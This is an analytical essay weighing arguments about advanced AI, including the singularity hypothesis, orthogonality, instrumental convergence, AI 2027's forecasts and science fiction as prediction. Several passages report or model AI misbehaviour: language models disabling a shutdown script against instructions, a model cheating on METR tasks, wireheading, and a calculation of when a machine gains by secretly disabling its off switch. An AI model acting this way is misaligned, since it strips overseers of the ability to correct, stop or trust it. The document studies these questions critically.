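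In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stated the argument as a set of premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
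3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. To support the first premise, Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it too. To support the second, he argued that engineers can usually improve a method once it works. He made an exception for simulating a human brain, because a more accurate simulation would be no more intelligent than the brain.

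The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each system designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 50 generations, the latest system is about 117 times as intelligent as the first (1.1⁵⁰). But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no system is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. Chalmers discussed this second case and thought it the most promising way to resist his argument.

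### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but argues that no one has shown its intelligence would then keep growing fast enough to produce a singularity. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, drug companies got more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.

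Another is that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a computation without limit but can't speed up the rest, the computation will never run more than ten times as fast. Thorstad also expects shortages of energy and materials, and limits set by the laws of physics. He complains that Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with a single comparison, between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person, who did not. Turing was working at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made.

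Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence contains a more mathematical version of the argument, in which the growth of intelligence I equals the research effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. If effort rises in proportion to I while difficulty falls as 1/I, then

dI/dt = kI², which gives I = I₀/(1 − kI₀t),

where I₀ is the starting level and k is a constant. Intelligence becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/(kI₀). In Bostrom's own example this takes 18 months. He inferred the falling difficulty from the steady doubling of computer capacity, which he assumed had taken a roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort needed to keep chips improving at that pace rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. This is a serious objection to Bostrom's model, because it suggests that the difficulty was rising.

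Thorstad's argument from performance is weaker. He observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains on measures such as Elo ratings in chess, and invites his opponents to name a measure that grows exponentially. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A steady rise in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds. METR's time horizons, first published a year after Thorstad's paper, have also grown exponentially. Neither example settles the matter, because nobody knows which scale measures intelligence. Chalmers had already noticed that an argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that scale.

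An explosion is still possible if new ideas become harder to find, because AI systems might add research effort faster than the difficulty rises. Suppose each doubling of their ability doubles the research they do, but the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much work. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, the entire infinite series of doublings takes four years. If each doubling instead requires three times as much work as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long and growth slows. METR's estimate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic suggests that the feedback has begun, but we can't tell from one figure for one company which of these cases we are in.

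*Rebooting the Singularity* offers another defence by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version is supposed to be easier to establish and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad would disagree that it is nearly as worrying, because he thinks slower growth would give people more time to respond and make it less likely that one system could gain control of everything.

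### Intelligence and goals

A very intelligent machine might still be harmless if intelligence brought good aims with it. Bostrom argued in 2012 that it doesn't, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. A system can apply this skill to almost any goal.
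3. More of the skill doesn't by itself give a system a different final goal.
4. So almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

A chess program illustrates the second premise. It rates positions and searches for moves that lead to high ratings. If a programmer reverses the sign of every rating, the same search will find losing moves as effectively as it previously found winning ones.

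Some philosophers think that a good enough reasoner would recognise moral truths and act on them. They can reject Bostrom's first premise, which leaves moral insight out of "intelligence". But this doesn't help them much, because a system that planned excellently but had no moral insight would be dangerous whatever we called its ability. A better criticism is that the conclusion is only about what is possible in principle, so it gives no reason to expect any particular goal, good or bad, in the systems developers build.

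### Why most goals might favour staying on

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to fill that gap in 2008, and Bostrom developed the idea four years later under the name instrumental convergence. The argument about shutdown that appeared earlier as an example is one case of it:

1. A capable system chooses actions that it expects to serve its goal.
2. For most goals, a system can achieve more if it stays switched on, keeps the same goal, and has more money, energy and computing power.
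3. So most capable systems have a reason to avoid shutdown, to protect their goals and to acquire resources.

Omohundro's example was a robot built to play chess. He thought that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being turned off, because it could not win games while off.

Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove theorems to this effect. In a simple example of the idea, a machine can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we pick its goal by giving each of the four outcomes a random score, the machine must stay on to reach the best outcome under 75 per cent of possible goals. If staying on leads to 99 outcomes instead of three, the figure rises to 99 per cent.

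The percentages depend on how we count outcomes. If we distinguish three things people might do after the machine shuts down, the two options are equal again. Developers also don't pick goals at random. Alex Turner, who proved several of the theorems, softened one of his early claims in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. Both sides of an equation depended on the same variable, which made the link "a bit tautological". He still thought a fully general theorem probably existed. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to results of this kind.

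*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, June 2026) argues that people who fear for humanity's survival need a strong version of the thesis, and that none of its leading defences establishes one. A numerical example shows how the versions differ. Suppose a machine has a 95 per cent chance of finishing its task if it leaves its off switch working, and a 99 per cent chance if it secretly disables the switch. It has a reason to disable the switch. But if people catch it half the time and then stop the task for good, its chance of finishing falls to 49.5 per cent, so it should leave the switch alone. Disabling the switch improves its chance of finishing only if people would catch it less than about 4 per cent of the time.

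Thorstad's opponents can reply that a more capable machine would get caught less often, so the weak version turns into the strong one as ability grows. I think this is their best reply, but it adds a new premise, that machines will improve at avoiding detection faster than people improve at detecting them. That premise is a forecast, and no definition of "goal" or "intelligence" can establish it.

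### Deriving what known laws allow

Engineers have sometimes reasoned successfully about machines that nobody could yet build. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the laws of physics would allow someone to write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, though he didn't know how to do it. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. The engineer Eric Drexler, in a 1991 essay, called reasoning of Feynman's kind exploratory engineering, the study of what known laws permit, regardless of what present tools can make.

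Spaceflight is the clearest case. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation that follows from the conservation of momentum. When a rocket of mass m throws gas backwards at speed v_e, its own speed rises by a small amount dv as its mass changes by dm, and

m dv = −v_e dm.

Adding up these small changes from the starting mass m₀ to the final mass m₁ gives

Δv = v_e ln(m₀/m₁), or m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/v_e).

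Reaching a low orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres per second. The ratio of the rocket's mass at launch to its mass after burning the propellant is then e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5. Out of every 100 tonnes on the launch pad, 88 must be propellant, leaving 12 for the tanks, engines and cargo. With exhaust at 3 kilometres per second, the ratio would be about 23, and less than 5 tonnes would be left.

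Tsiolkovsky could derive the rocket equation without knowing how to build a pump or cool an engine. Designers could also use it to decide what to work on, since it implies that faster exhaust and lighter tanks greatly improve a rocket's performance. In the terms used earlier, it is a level 3 forecast, a constraint that any answer must meet. It didn't predict the date of the first launch, and it covers only vehicles that carry all the material they expel, so it wouldn't apply to a lift on a cable into space.

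Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, proposed doing the same for AI. They wanted to predict how whole classes of future systems would behave from their mathematical structure, whereas engineers could test only the systems they already had. Their main example was AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had defined:

1. The agent considers every possible world that a computer program could describe.
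2. It gives simpler worlds more weight. A program that is ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much (2¹⁰).
3. It changes the weights as it makes observations.
4. It picks the action with the highest expected reward.

Nobody could run AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, but versions limited to finite worlds are computable, and a rough approximation can play Pac-Man. Muehlhauser and Hibbard admitted that some experts see no path from AIXI to human-level AI. AIXI's advantage was that researchers could prove things about it.

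### Whether AI has such laws

Some laws apply to every possible AI system. At room temperature, any computer that erases a bit of information must give off at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. Like the rocket equation, these limits hold regardless of design, but they have little bearing on what an advanced system would do. For example, a planner can be dangerous even though it can't determine whether every program will stop.

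The arguments about goals need something closer to a law of behaviour, and the usual candidate is the theory of rational choice. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it starts with B, it will pay a penny to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. It then has B again and three pennies fewer. Omohundro thought that capable systems would notice such losses and correct them, until they behaved as if they were maximising a single quantity.

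A rocket cannot break the conservation of momentum, but an AI system can repeatedly break the rules of rational choice and just do somewhat worse. Those rules constrain a system only as far as someone punishes its mistakes or trains them away. The formula for GPT-4's loss, by contrast, fits the measurements well, but OpenAI obtained it from one family of models, so we can't assume it holds for a different design.

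AI therefore has laws about computation in general and regularities about particular designs, but it still lacks a law from which we could infer that a very capable system will resist shutdown. The theorems about AIXI are secure, like the rocket equation. But engineers know that the rocket equation applies to rockets, while it is an open question whether the AI systems people build will resemble the agents in the theorems.

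### Four claims from before deep learning

If arguments about AI are independent of design, they should still hold after the field's recent change in methods. Until about 2012, many researchers built AI systems out of rules and symbols written by hand. Most then turned to deep learning, in which large networks learn from data. Thorstad warns that safety methods designed for the older systems may be largely irrelevant to the newer ones.

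Chalmers's premise about improvement is one claim that carried over to language models. He wrote in 2010 that if people made an AI by machine learning, they would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and extend the training. This did not depend on which algorithm they used. Developers have since improved language models in this way, and the time horizon measured by METR rose from one hour to about twelve in the year to February 2026. This supports the claim only in part, because Chalmers was writing about what happens after AI reaches the human level.

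A claim about rewards had to be restated to apply to language models. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proved that several kinds of AIXI-like agents would take control of their reward signal and neglect the task it was meant to measure. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and stopped eating. Language models receive no reward signal while in use, so the theorem doesn't describe them. But developers train them by rewarding answers that score well, and cheating can score well. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks is an example. The restated claim is that training by reward tends to produce behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour the developers didn't want.

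The proposed solution held up less well than the description of the problem. In 2012 Bill Hibbard showed that an agent could avoid wireheading if its designers defined its goal in terms of its internal model of the world. Nobody defines a language model's goals that way, so developers have no obvious place to apply his solution.

Omohundro's claim about shutdown has survived in a weaker form. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that several language models sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a simple task, even when their instructions told them not to interfere. This fits his prediction better than most people would have expected in 2008. However, the models often allowed the shutdown, and small changes in the instructions made a large difference. They may also have learned in training to get around obstacles, without calculating how to serve a long-range goal. This tendency depends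 on training and wording, whereas Omohundro argued for one that would hold for almost any system.

In a 1996 article, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky extrapolated the growth of computing speed and expected a singularity, meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence, by 2021. He argued that once machines did the research, the first doubling of speed would take two years and each later doubling half as long as the one before, so that all the doublings would fit into four years. Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete, and 2021 passed without a singularity. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

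Chalmers warned against using hardware trends because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and that "no-one has come close to finding them yet". He was right about the date, but algorithms were only part of the obstacle. Researchers had been training neural networks since the 1980s, and much of the later improvement came from far more data and computing power, although new designs mattered too.

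Four claims are too few to give a success rate, particularly when we chose them after seeing how things turned out, but they do suggest where the arguments are weak. Ring and Orseau's 2011 proof is still valid, but it assumes a reward-maximising agent, and deep learning produced systems that fit that description only loosely.

### If "intelligence" and "goal" do not survive

Kuhn's work suggests how all these arguments could fail at once. A mature science of minds might drop the concepts of "intelligence" and "goal", as chemistry dropped "phlogiston", or split each into separate concepts, as relativity split Newton's "mass". An argument about what any highly intelligent system must do could then be valid and still describe nothing real, like a chemist's argument in 1770 about what anything rich in phlogiston must do.

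Critics have made complaints of this kind without mentioning Kuhn. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give a talk on his argument and objected, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that he would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's article does define them, but only by comparison with human intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom AI Myths quotes, thinks that intelligence makes sense only relative to a problem. On his view, an octopus is specialised in the problem of being an octopus and a human in the problem of being human, so no single scale places a machine above both. This point about scales is still a good one, but his evidence from AI is out of date. He described systems that could only play Go or classify images, whereas general-purpose language models now write programs and rank battery electrolytes by conductivity.

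Chalmers prepared a reply by restating his argument without the word "intelligence". He needs only two capacities, which he calls G and H:

1. People can create systems with more of capacity G than they have themselves.
2. An increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
3. Large enough increases in G always produce some increase in H, a capacity that we care about.
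4. So, absent defeaters, G will explode and H will explode with it.

G might be the ability to program, and H some kind of reasoning. A later science could drop the word "intelligence" without affecting any of these lines.

The third line of the restated argument is an empirical premise, which was easy to miss when the argument relied on the word "intelligence". People who are good at one intellectual task tend to be good at others, but machines may not be. The models that METR tested in 2026, for example, were much better at long programming tasks than at designing new evaluations. If programming ability exploded and judgment did not, the result would be much less dramatic than what Good described.

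We can restate "goal" in a similar way. The claim that a system wants to stay on because of its goal becomes the claim that training a system to complete tasks also makes it more likely to disable whatever would stop it, including an off switch. Experimenters can test this without agreeing on what a goal is. Physicists in 1900 could predict an electron's speed before they had the concepts of relativity. Here too, the safest conclusions are about things people can observe. The statement that nobody could switch a system off will probably still make sense in a later science of minds.

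Chalmers could defend his argument this way because he already had words for programming and reasoning to replace "intelligence". But nobody can restate an argument in terms that scientists have not invented yet, or know in advance that every step will still hold in those terms. For example, a Newtonian could have argued that no body can have less mass than its parts, and that conclusion would have become false when physicists changed the concept of mass.

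### From "if" to "then"

Even a sound conditional argument can mislead people about what to expect. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made this criticism of the ethics of nanotechnology in 2007. Writers would argue that if some barely possible technology were developed, then it would have a consequence that demanded attention now. By the end of the passage they were treating the technology as if it were on its way. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) applies his phrase for this, "radical foreshortening of the conditional", to writing about AI.

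A numerical example shows the mistake. Suppose a writer gives AI+ a probability of 0.5 this century, AI++ a probability of 0.3 if there is AI+, and a catastrophe a probability of 0.2 if there is AI++. Her probability for a catastrophe by this route is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.03. If she spends the whole article on the last step, her readers may think the probability is 0.2.

This criticism concerns how people use the arguments and doesn't challenge their premises. A defender can keep the claims conditional and still think the subject important, as Chalmers does when he writes that even a small chance of a singularity would justify thinking about it. Three per cent is a high probability for a catastrophe. Nordmann would answer that attention is limited, and that time spent on remote possibilities is taken from problems people already have. Neither side can settle this by logic, because it depends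 on how large the probabilities are and what else people could do with the time.

Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science, defended speculation on other grounds in 2021. He argued that philosophers judge it too narrowly when they ask only how much evidence supports it. They should ask what the speculation is for, because a poorly supported idea can still be productive if it opens up a line of research or shows scientists what evidence to look for. Speculation that suggests nothing to look for falls short of this standard, even if nobody can refute it. Ring and Orseau's work meets it because they described a kind of failure that researchers could look for in real systems, although the agents in the proof never existed.

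In *Future value change*, a paper on how moral values may shift, Hopster argues that a possibility should count as realistic only if it has some positive support, such as a known mechanism or a historical precedent. Being consistent with what we know isn't enough. A machine that interferes with its own shutdown has such support, since experimenters have now seen this on a small scale. An intelligence explosion has a plausible mechanism in AI systems that speed up AI research, but it has no precedent.

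Bareis and two co-authors checked how well the academic literature meets such demands. In September 2024 they searched two databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for work on existential risk from AI (the risk that it will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). They found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates, and kept 81 papers after reading the abstracts and then the texts. At least two of them read each paper.

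Bareis and colleagues found that many authors defined AI by comparison with humans, and that a considerable proportion relied on consciousness or self-awareness to explain how people would lose control. Calculated probabilities were very common. Almost no paper discussed the chips, money, companies and politics that any future AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues accept that speculation can stimulate the imagination, but they want authors to start from such facts. They also worry that confident numbers make guesses look like expert knowledge.

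The complaint about chips and money is fair, and it also applies to Good and Chalmers, who wrote as if designing a better machine were the same as having one. The complaint about consciousness doesn't affect the best arguments. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour so that his conclusion holds whether or not the machine is conscious, and the argument about shutdown doesn't depend on awareness either. The review also gives few counts, so readers can't tell whether "many" means 20 papers or 60. Because Bareis and colleagues searched only indexed publications, they left out the books, blogs and reports where much of this debate takes place.

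They also claim that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged more or less plausible. That is true of an invented scene about the distant future, but their sample includes Thorstad's paper, in which he gives evidence against particular premises about growth. Critics can refute an argument this way long before anyone finds out what advanced AI will do.

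## Speculation about advanced AI as science fiction

People who reject arguments like Bostrom's or Chalmers's often call them science fiction. The label can mean that a text belongs to a genre, or that nobody should take it seriously. A science fiction novel can contain accurate forecasts, so critics need more than the label to show that a claim about AI is wrong.

### One novelty and its consequences

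The critic Darko Suvin defined science fiction in the 1970s, and most scholars trace the academic study of the genre to his work, according to the Oxford Research Encyclopedia's *Science Fiction*. He thought that a science fiction story takes place in a world unlike the author's own, which readers can make sense of by reasoning. Parrinder, in *Revisiting Suvin's Poetics of Science Fiction*, quotes his further condition that one invented novelty, or "novum", must dominate the story and be "validated by cognitive logic". This means that the author must work out consistently what would follow from the novelty.

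Isabella Hermann, quoted in Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), explains that the novelty in science fiction doesn't have to be possible, as long as readers can imagine it within the world of the story. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction defines science fiction a little more strictly, as set in worlds that don't exist but arguably could, and classes stories set in impossible worlds as fantasy.

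Good's essay on the ultraintelligent machine is structured much like a science fiction story, in that it introduces one novelty and works out the consequences. But Good, like others who make claims about real machines, had to justify more than a novelist does. A novelist can write about a machine that resists being switched off because its inventor gave it a fear of death, and the story works as long as the machine behaves consistently. Omohundro had to show that machines with almost any goal would have a reason to resist. A novelist also needn't believe that anyone will ever build such a machine, but someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of one by 2035 has to justify that figure.

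Critics who dismiss something as "science fiction" usually mean that it is impossible, that it is far off, or that nobody has given good evidence for it. Any of these may be true, but the critic has to argue for it. A reader in 1914 could correctly have called the atomic bomb science fiction, since it existed only in a novel by H. G. Wells.

### Atomic bombs before nuclear physics

Wells got the idea from the chemist Frederick Soddy. Between 1901 and 1903, Soddy and Ernest Rutherford worked out that radioactive atoms turn into atoms of other elements and release far more energy than any chemical reaction. In 1904 Soddy told an audience of British military engineers that anyone who learned to control this release would have a weapon that could destroy the Earth. He was more hopeful in *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), which described how people with so much energy could farm the deserts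 and thaw the poles.

Wells dedicated *The World Set Free* (1914) to Soddy's book. A professor in the novel tells his audience that 14 ounces of uranium contain at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal. Splitting every atom would release about as much energy as 1,000 tons, so his figure was too low, but within a factor of ten.

The story fits Suvin's definition well. Its novelty is a way to release energy from heavy atoms on demand, and Wells traced the consequences. A physicist makes the discovery in 1933. Atomic engines enter industry in 1953 and put many people out of work. In 1956 a world war breaks out, and airmen drop atomic bombs on cities by hand. The survivors set up a world government.

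Wells was right that people would release this energy, that they would use it for both power and weapons, and that a single aircraft could then destroy a city. His date for the engines was close, since the first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in the Soviet Union in 1954. But he put the bombs eleven years too late, and no world government followed them. He also got the explosion wrong. His bombs release half their energy in 17 days, half of the remainder in the next 17, and so on. The Hiroshima bomb released almost all of its energy in about a millionth of a second.

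Leading physicists were more sceptical than Wells. Soddy returned to the danger in *Science and Life* (1920). Robert Millikan, who had won the Nobel Prize in physics, replied in *Scribner's Magazine* in 1930 that the newer evidence made it highly improbable that people could tap any appreciable amount of energy from the atom.

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had a good reason. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each split released about 17 million electronvolts. At 250,000 electronvolts per proton, the process produces a surplus only if at least one proton in about 70 splits an atom, and far fewer than one in a million did. But Rutherford wrongly assumed that nobody would find a better method.

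The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had read Wells's novel the year before, saw a newspaper report of the speech and thought of a better method within weeks. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so an atom's nucleus doesn't repel them as it repels protons. Szilard's idea was a chain reaction:

1. A neutron enters a nucleus, which releases energy and two more neutrons.
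2. Each of those neutrons enters another nucleus and does the same.
3. The number of reactions doubles with each round. The 80th doubling brings it to 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is the number of atoms in roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

After the first neutron, nobody has to supply any energy, so Rutherford's objection no longer applies. Szilard didn't know which element would work, and beryllium, one of his early candidates, was wrong. But he knew that the element had to give off more than one neutron for each one it absorbed. This constraint on the answer is a level 3 forecast in our terms. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons split uranium, and within a few months Szilard and others had measured the extra neutrons.

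Szilard took Wells's novel seriously. In 1934 he sent pages of it to a British industrialist, with a letter suggesting that the writers' forecast might prove more accurate than the scientists'. He also applied for patents on the chain reaction, and later gave one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, explaining that he knew from Wells what the invention would mean.

The novel showed Szilard the consequences, but the discovery of the neutron gave him reason to believe in a chain reaction. A physicist who had read only the novel could not have answered Rutherford. We also remember this prediction because it came true. In 1901 Wells wrote that he couldn't imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking, and people retell that much less often.

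### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

A fairer test needs a list of hits and misses compiled without picking out the famous ones. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes one that Karnofsky commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research, which he asked to score three mid-twentieth-century science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the genre's "Big Three", so he couldn't favour writers he already knew to be good forecasters.

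Arb ignored their fiction, which is sensible, because a novelist may not believe that the events in a story will happen. According to Big Issue, Asimov's story in which nobody ever climbs Everest came out seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top. Arb's staff searched about a third of the three authors' nonfiction, 475 files of books, essays and interviews, for predictions about technology. They marked each one as correct, incorrect, or ambiguous or a near miss, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. Karnofsky then used only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

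| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 23 | 129 | 19 |
| Incorrect | 29 | 148 | 41 |
| Ambiguous or near miss | 14 | 48 | 7 |
| Share correct, without the ambiguous row | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Share correct, if that row counts as wrong | 35% | 40% | 28% |
| Share correct among difficult predictions | 48% | 58% | 6% |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky thinks that getting nearly half of such predictions right is impressive, though he admits he has no benchmark for comparison. We can learn little from a hit rate unless we know how hard the predictions were, and the scorers rated difficulty by guessing what people had found obvious decades earlier.

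Those guesses aren't easy to make. Leech, who runs Arb, recalls often smirking at an old claim, then realising it had come true under another name. This is a good reason not to reject a prediction just because it sounds like science fiction. But it also means a scorer has to decide whether the modern thing is what the author had in mind, and a generous scorer will find more matches.

The programmer Dan Luu thinks that Arb and Karnofsky were too generous. He counts a near miss as a miss, and objects that Arb gave credit for statements that something "may well" happen, which nothing could prove wrong. Arb marked one passage as correct although it was mostly questions about how computers might affect professional sport. Luu scored other well-known futurists and found success rates of 10 per cent or less. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 per cent, but Luu checked the list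 they had cited and got 7 per cent. Success rates can therefore vary more between scorers than between forecasters.

Choosing the three writers by reputation doesn't fully remove the selection problem either, since writers whose predictions aged well may have been more likely to stay famous. Clarke also supplied more than two thirds of the scored predictions, so a combined hit rate would mostly reflect his accuracy.

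Karnofsky concludes that forecasts about advanced AI deserve attention because the forecasters work much harder on them than these three writers did on casual remarks. Luu replies that effort and stated probabilities don't help if the analysis is poor. The scores don't resolve this disagreement, because they mostly concern spaceflight and other technologies whose development people could follow step by step. They are some evidence against the view that all science fiction writers are useless forecasters.

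### AI 2027 as story and forecast

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published AI 2027, a story containing many predictions tied to dates. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. *The AI 2027 Report* (2025) quotes the writers' account of what they relied on, including extrapolated trends, expert feedback, and wargames in which people play the parts of governments and companies.

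They also relied on Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he wrote a similar scenario covering the years to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander praises that scenario's accuracy but lists some errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't come. Alexander co-wrote the new scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge.

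In early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the parts of AI 2027 that covered 2025. Their method has four steps:

1. Write down a detailed course of events.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following it, and if so, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the story.
4. Move the remaining dates earlier or later to match.

They estimated that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, and later raised the figure to 75. In the story, AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence over the course of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, those dates become about 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Their newer forecasts are earlier again.

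The single figure covers large differences between quantities. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, they had expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5, less than a fifth of the expected gain. But OpenAI's annual revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, slightly more than the 18 billion in the story. If some quantities are far behind the story and others are ahead, events may be taking a different course, which changing the story's speed won't correct.

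The overall figure also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category before combining the categories, to keep one subject from dominating. Without that step the mean would have been 75 per cent and the median 84. The step was sensible, but 65 per cent is a rough estimate.

An error in the original publication also made the forecast harder to grade. METR's time horizon at 80 per cent reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on their published graph, which was wrong. The forecast would therefore get a much lower grade if judged by the graph instead of the model. The forecasters disclosed both figures.

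Lifland and Kokotajlo rated most of the predictions without numbers "on pace". This is weaker evidence, because they were grading their own predictions and some were easy. For example, the story describes developers training a model to follow a written specification of how it should behave, which they acknowledge was already happening when they published. They also conceded a miss. They had imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now put the lead among American companies at two months at most.

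### Eight likely steps

The usual objection to scenarios like AI 2027 is that detail makes a story more convincing while making it less likely to come true. This is Rescher's trade-off between detail and security, but in a story it is easier to overlook. Suppose a story has eight steps, such as "a company automates its programming" and "a foreign government steals the model". Each has a probability of 0.8, given that all the earlier steps have happened. The probability of the whole story is then

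0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17.

A reader who finds every step likely may feel that the ending is likely too, although the story as told has only about a one in six chance of happening. Even if each step had a probability of 0.9, the whole story would have a probability of only 0.43.

People, including professional forecasters, do sometimes judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than one of the events in it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants at a forecasting conference about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the break would follow. The second scenario can't be more likely than the break alone, because it includes the break, but the average estimate for it was about three times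 as high. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be with that much detail. He agrees that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thinks that working through specific possibilities is valuable even if each one is unlikely. The grading supports him to some extent, because nobody could have found that progress on SWE-bench was so slow compared with the story if they had written only that AI would get better at programming.

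The arithmetic also doesn't show that the story's ending is unlikely. There may be other ways to reach it. If the eight steps fail somewhere, and the same ending then still has a probability of 0.3, its total probability is

0.17 + 0.83 × 0.3 ≈ 0.42.

More than half of the 0.3 probability of superintelligence comes from scenarios that AI 2027 doesn't describe. A critic who points to an unlikely detail in the story, such as the theft of a model in a particular month, therefore hasn't shown that superintelligence is unlikely. But the story isn't evidence for the 0.3 either, and that estimate needs separate support, such as measured trends.

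### Does fiction mislead people about AI?

Grba thinks science fiction has had a bad influence on AI research and public debate. He points out that Clarke, Asimov and many other authors have inspired generations of engineers, and argues that their stories can make some ideas seem established whether or not they are sound, so that people neglect the alternatives. He allows that fictional AI can be a useful metaphor in thought experiments, but argues that it can't provide valid forecasts or assessments of technology, because it is drama written for a popular audience.

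Grba makes a good point about drama. A film needs a conflict that lasts two hours and that people have some chance of winning, so its machines are probably more hostile and less competent than an accurate forecast would make them. But Grba mostly shows that engineers read science fiction, not that it misled them. A novel also influenced Szilard, and it helped him see that he should keep his patent secret. Grba's complaint that much of the genre is badly written has no bearing on whether its ideas about technology are correct.

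Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue instead that an idea's appearance in fiction is no evidence for or against it. They make this argument in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They imagine President Roosevelt dismissing Einstein and Szilard's 1939 letter about atomic bombs because he had already come across the idea in H. G. Wells's fiction. Roosevelt actually responded by setting up a committee on uranium. Yudkowsky and Soares advise ignoring the fiction and examining the technology directly.

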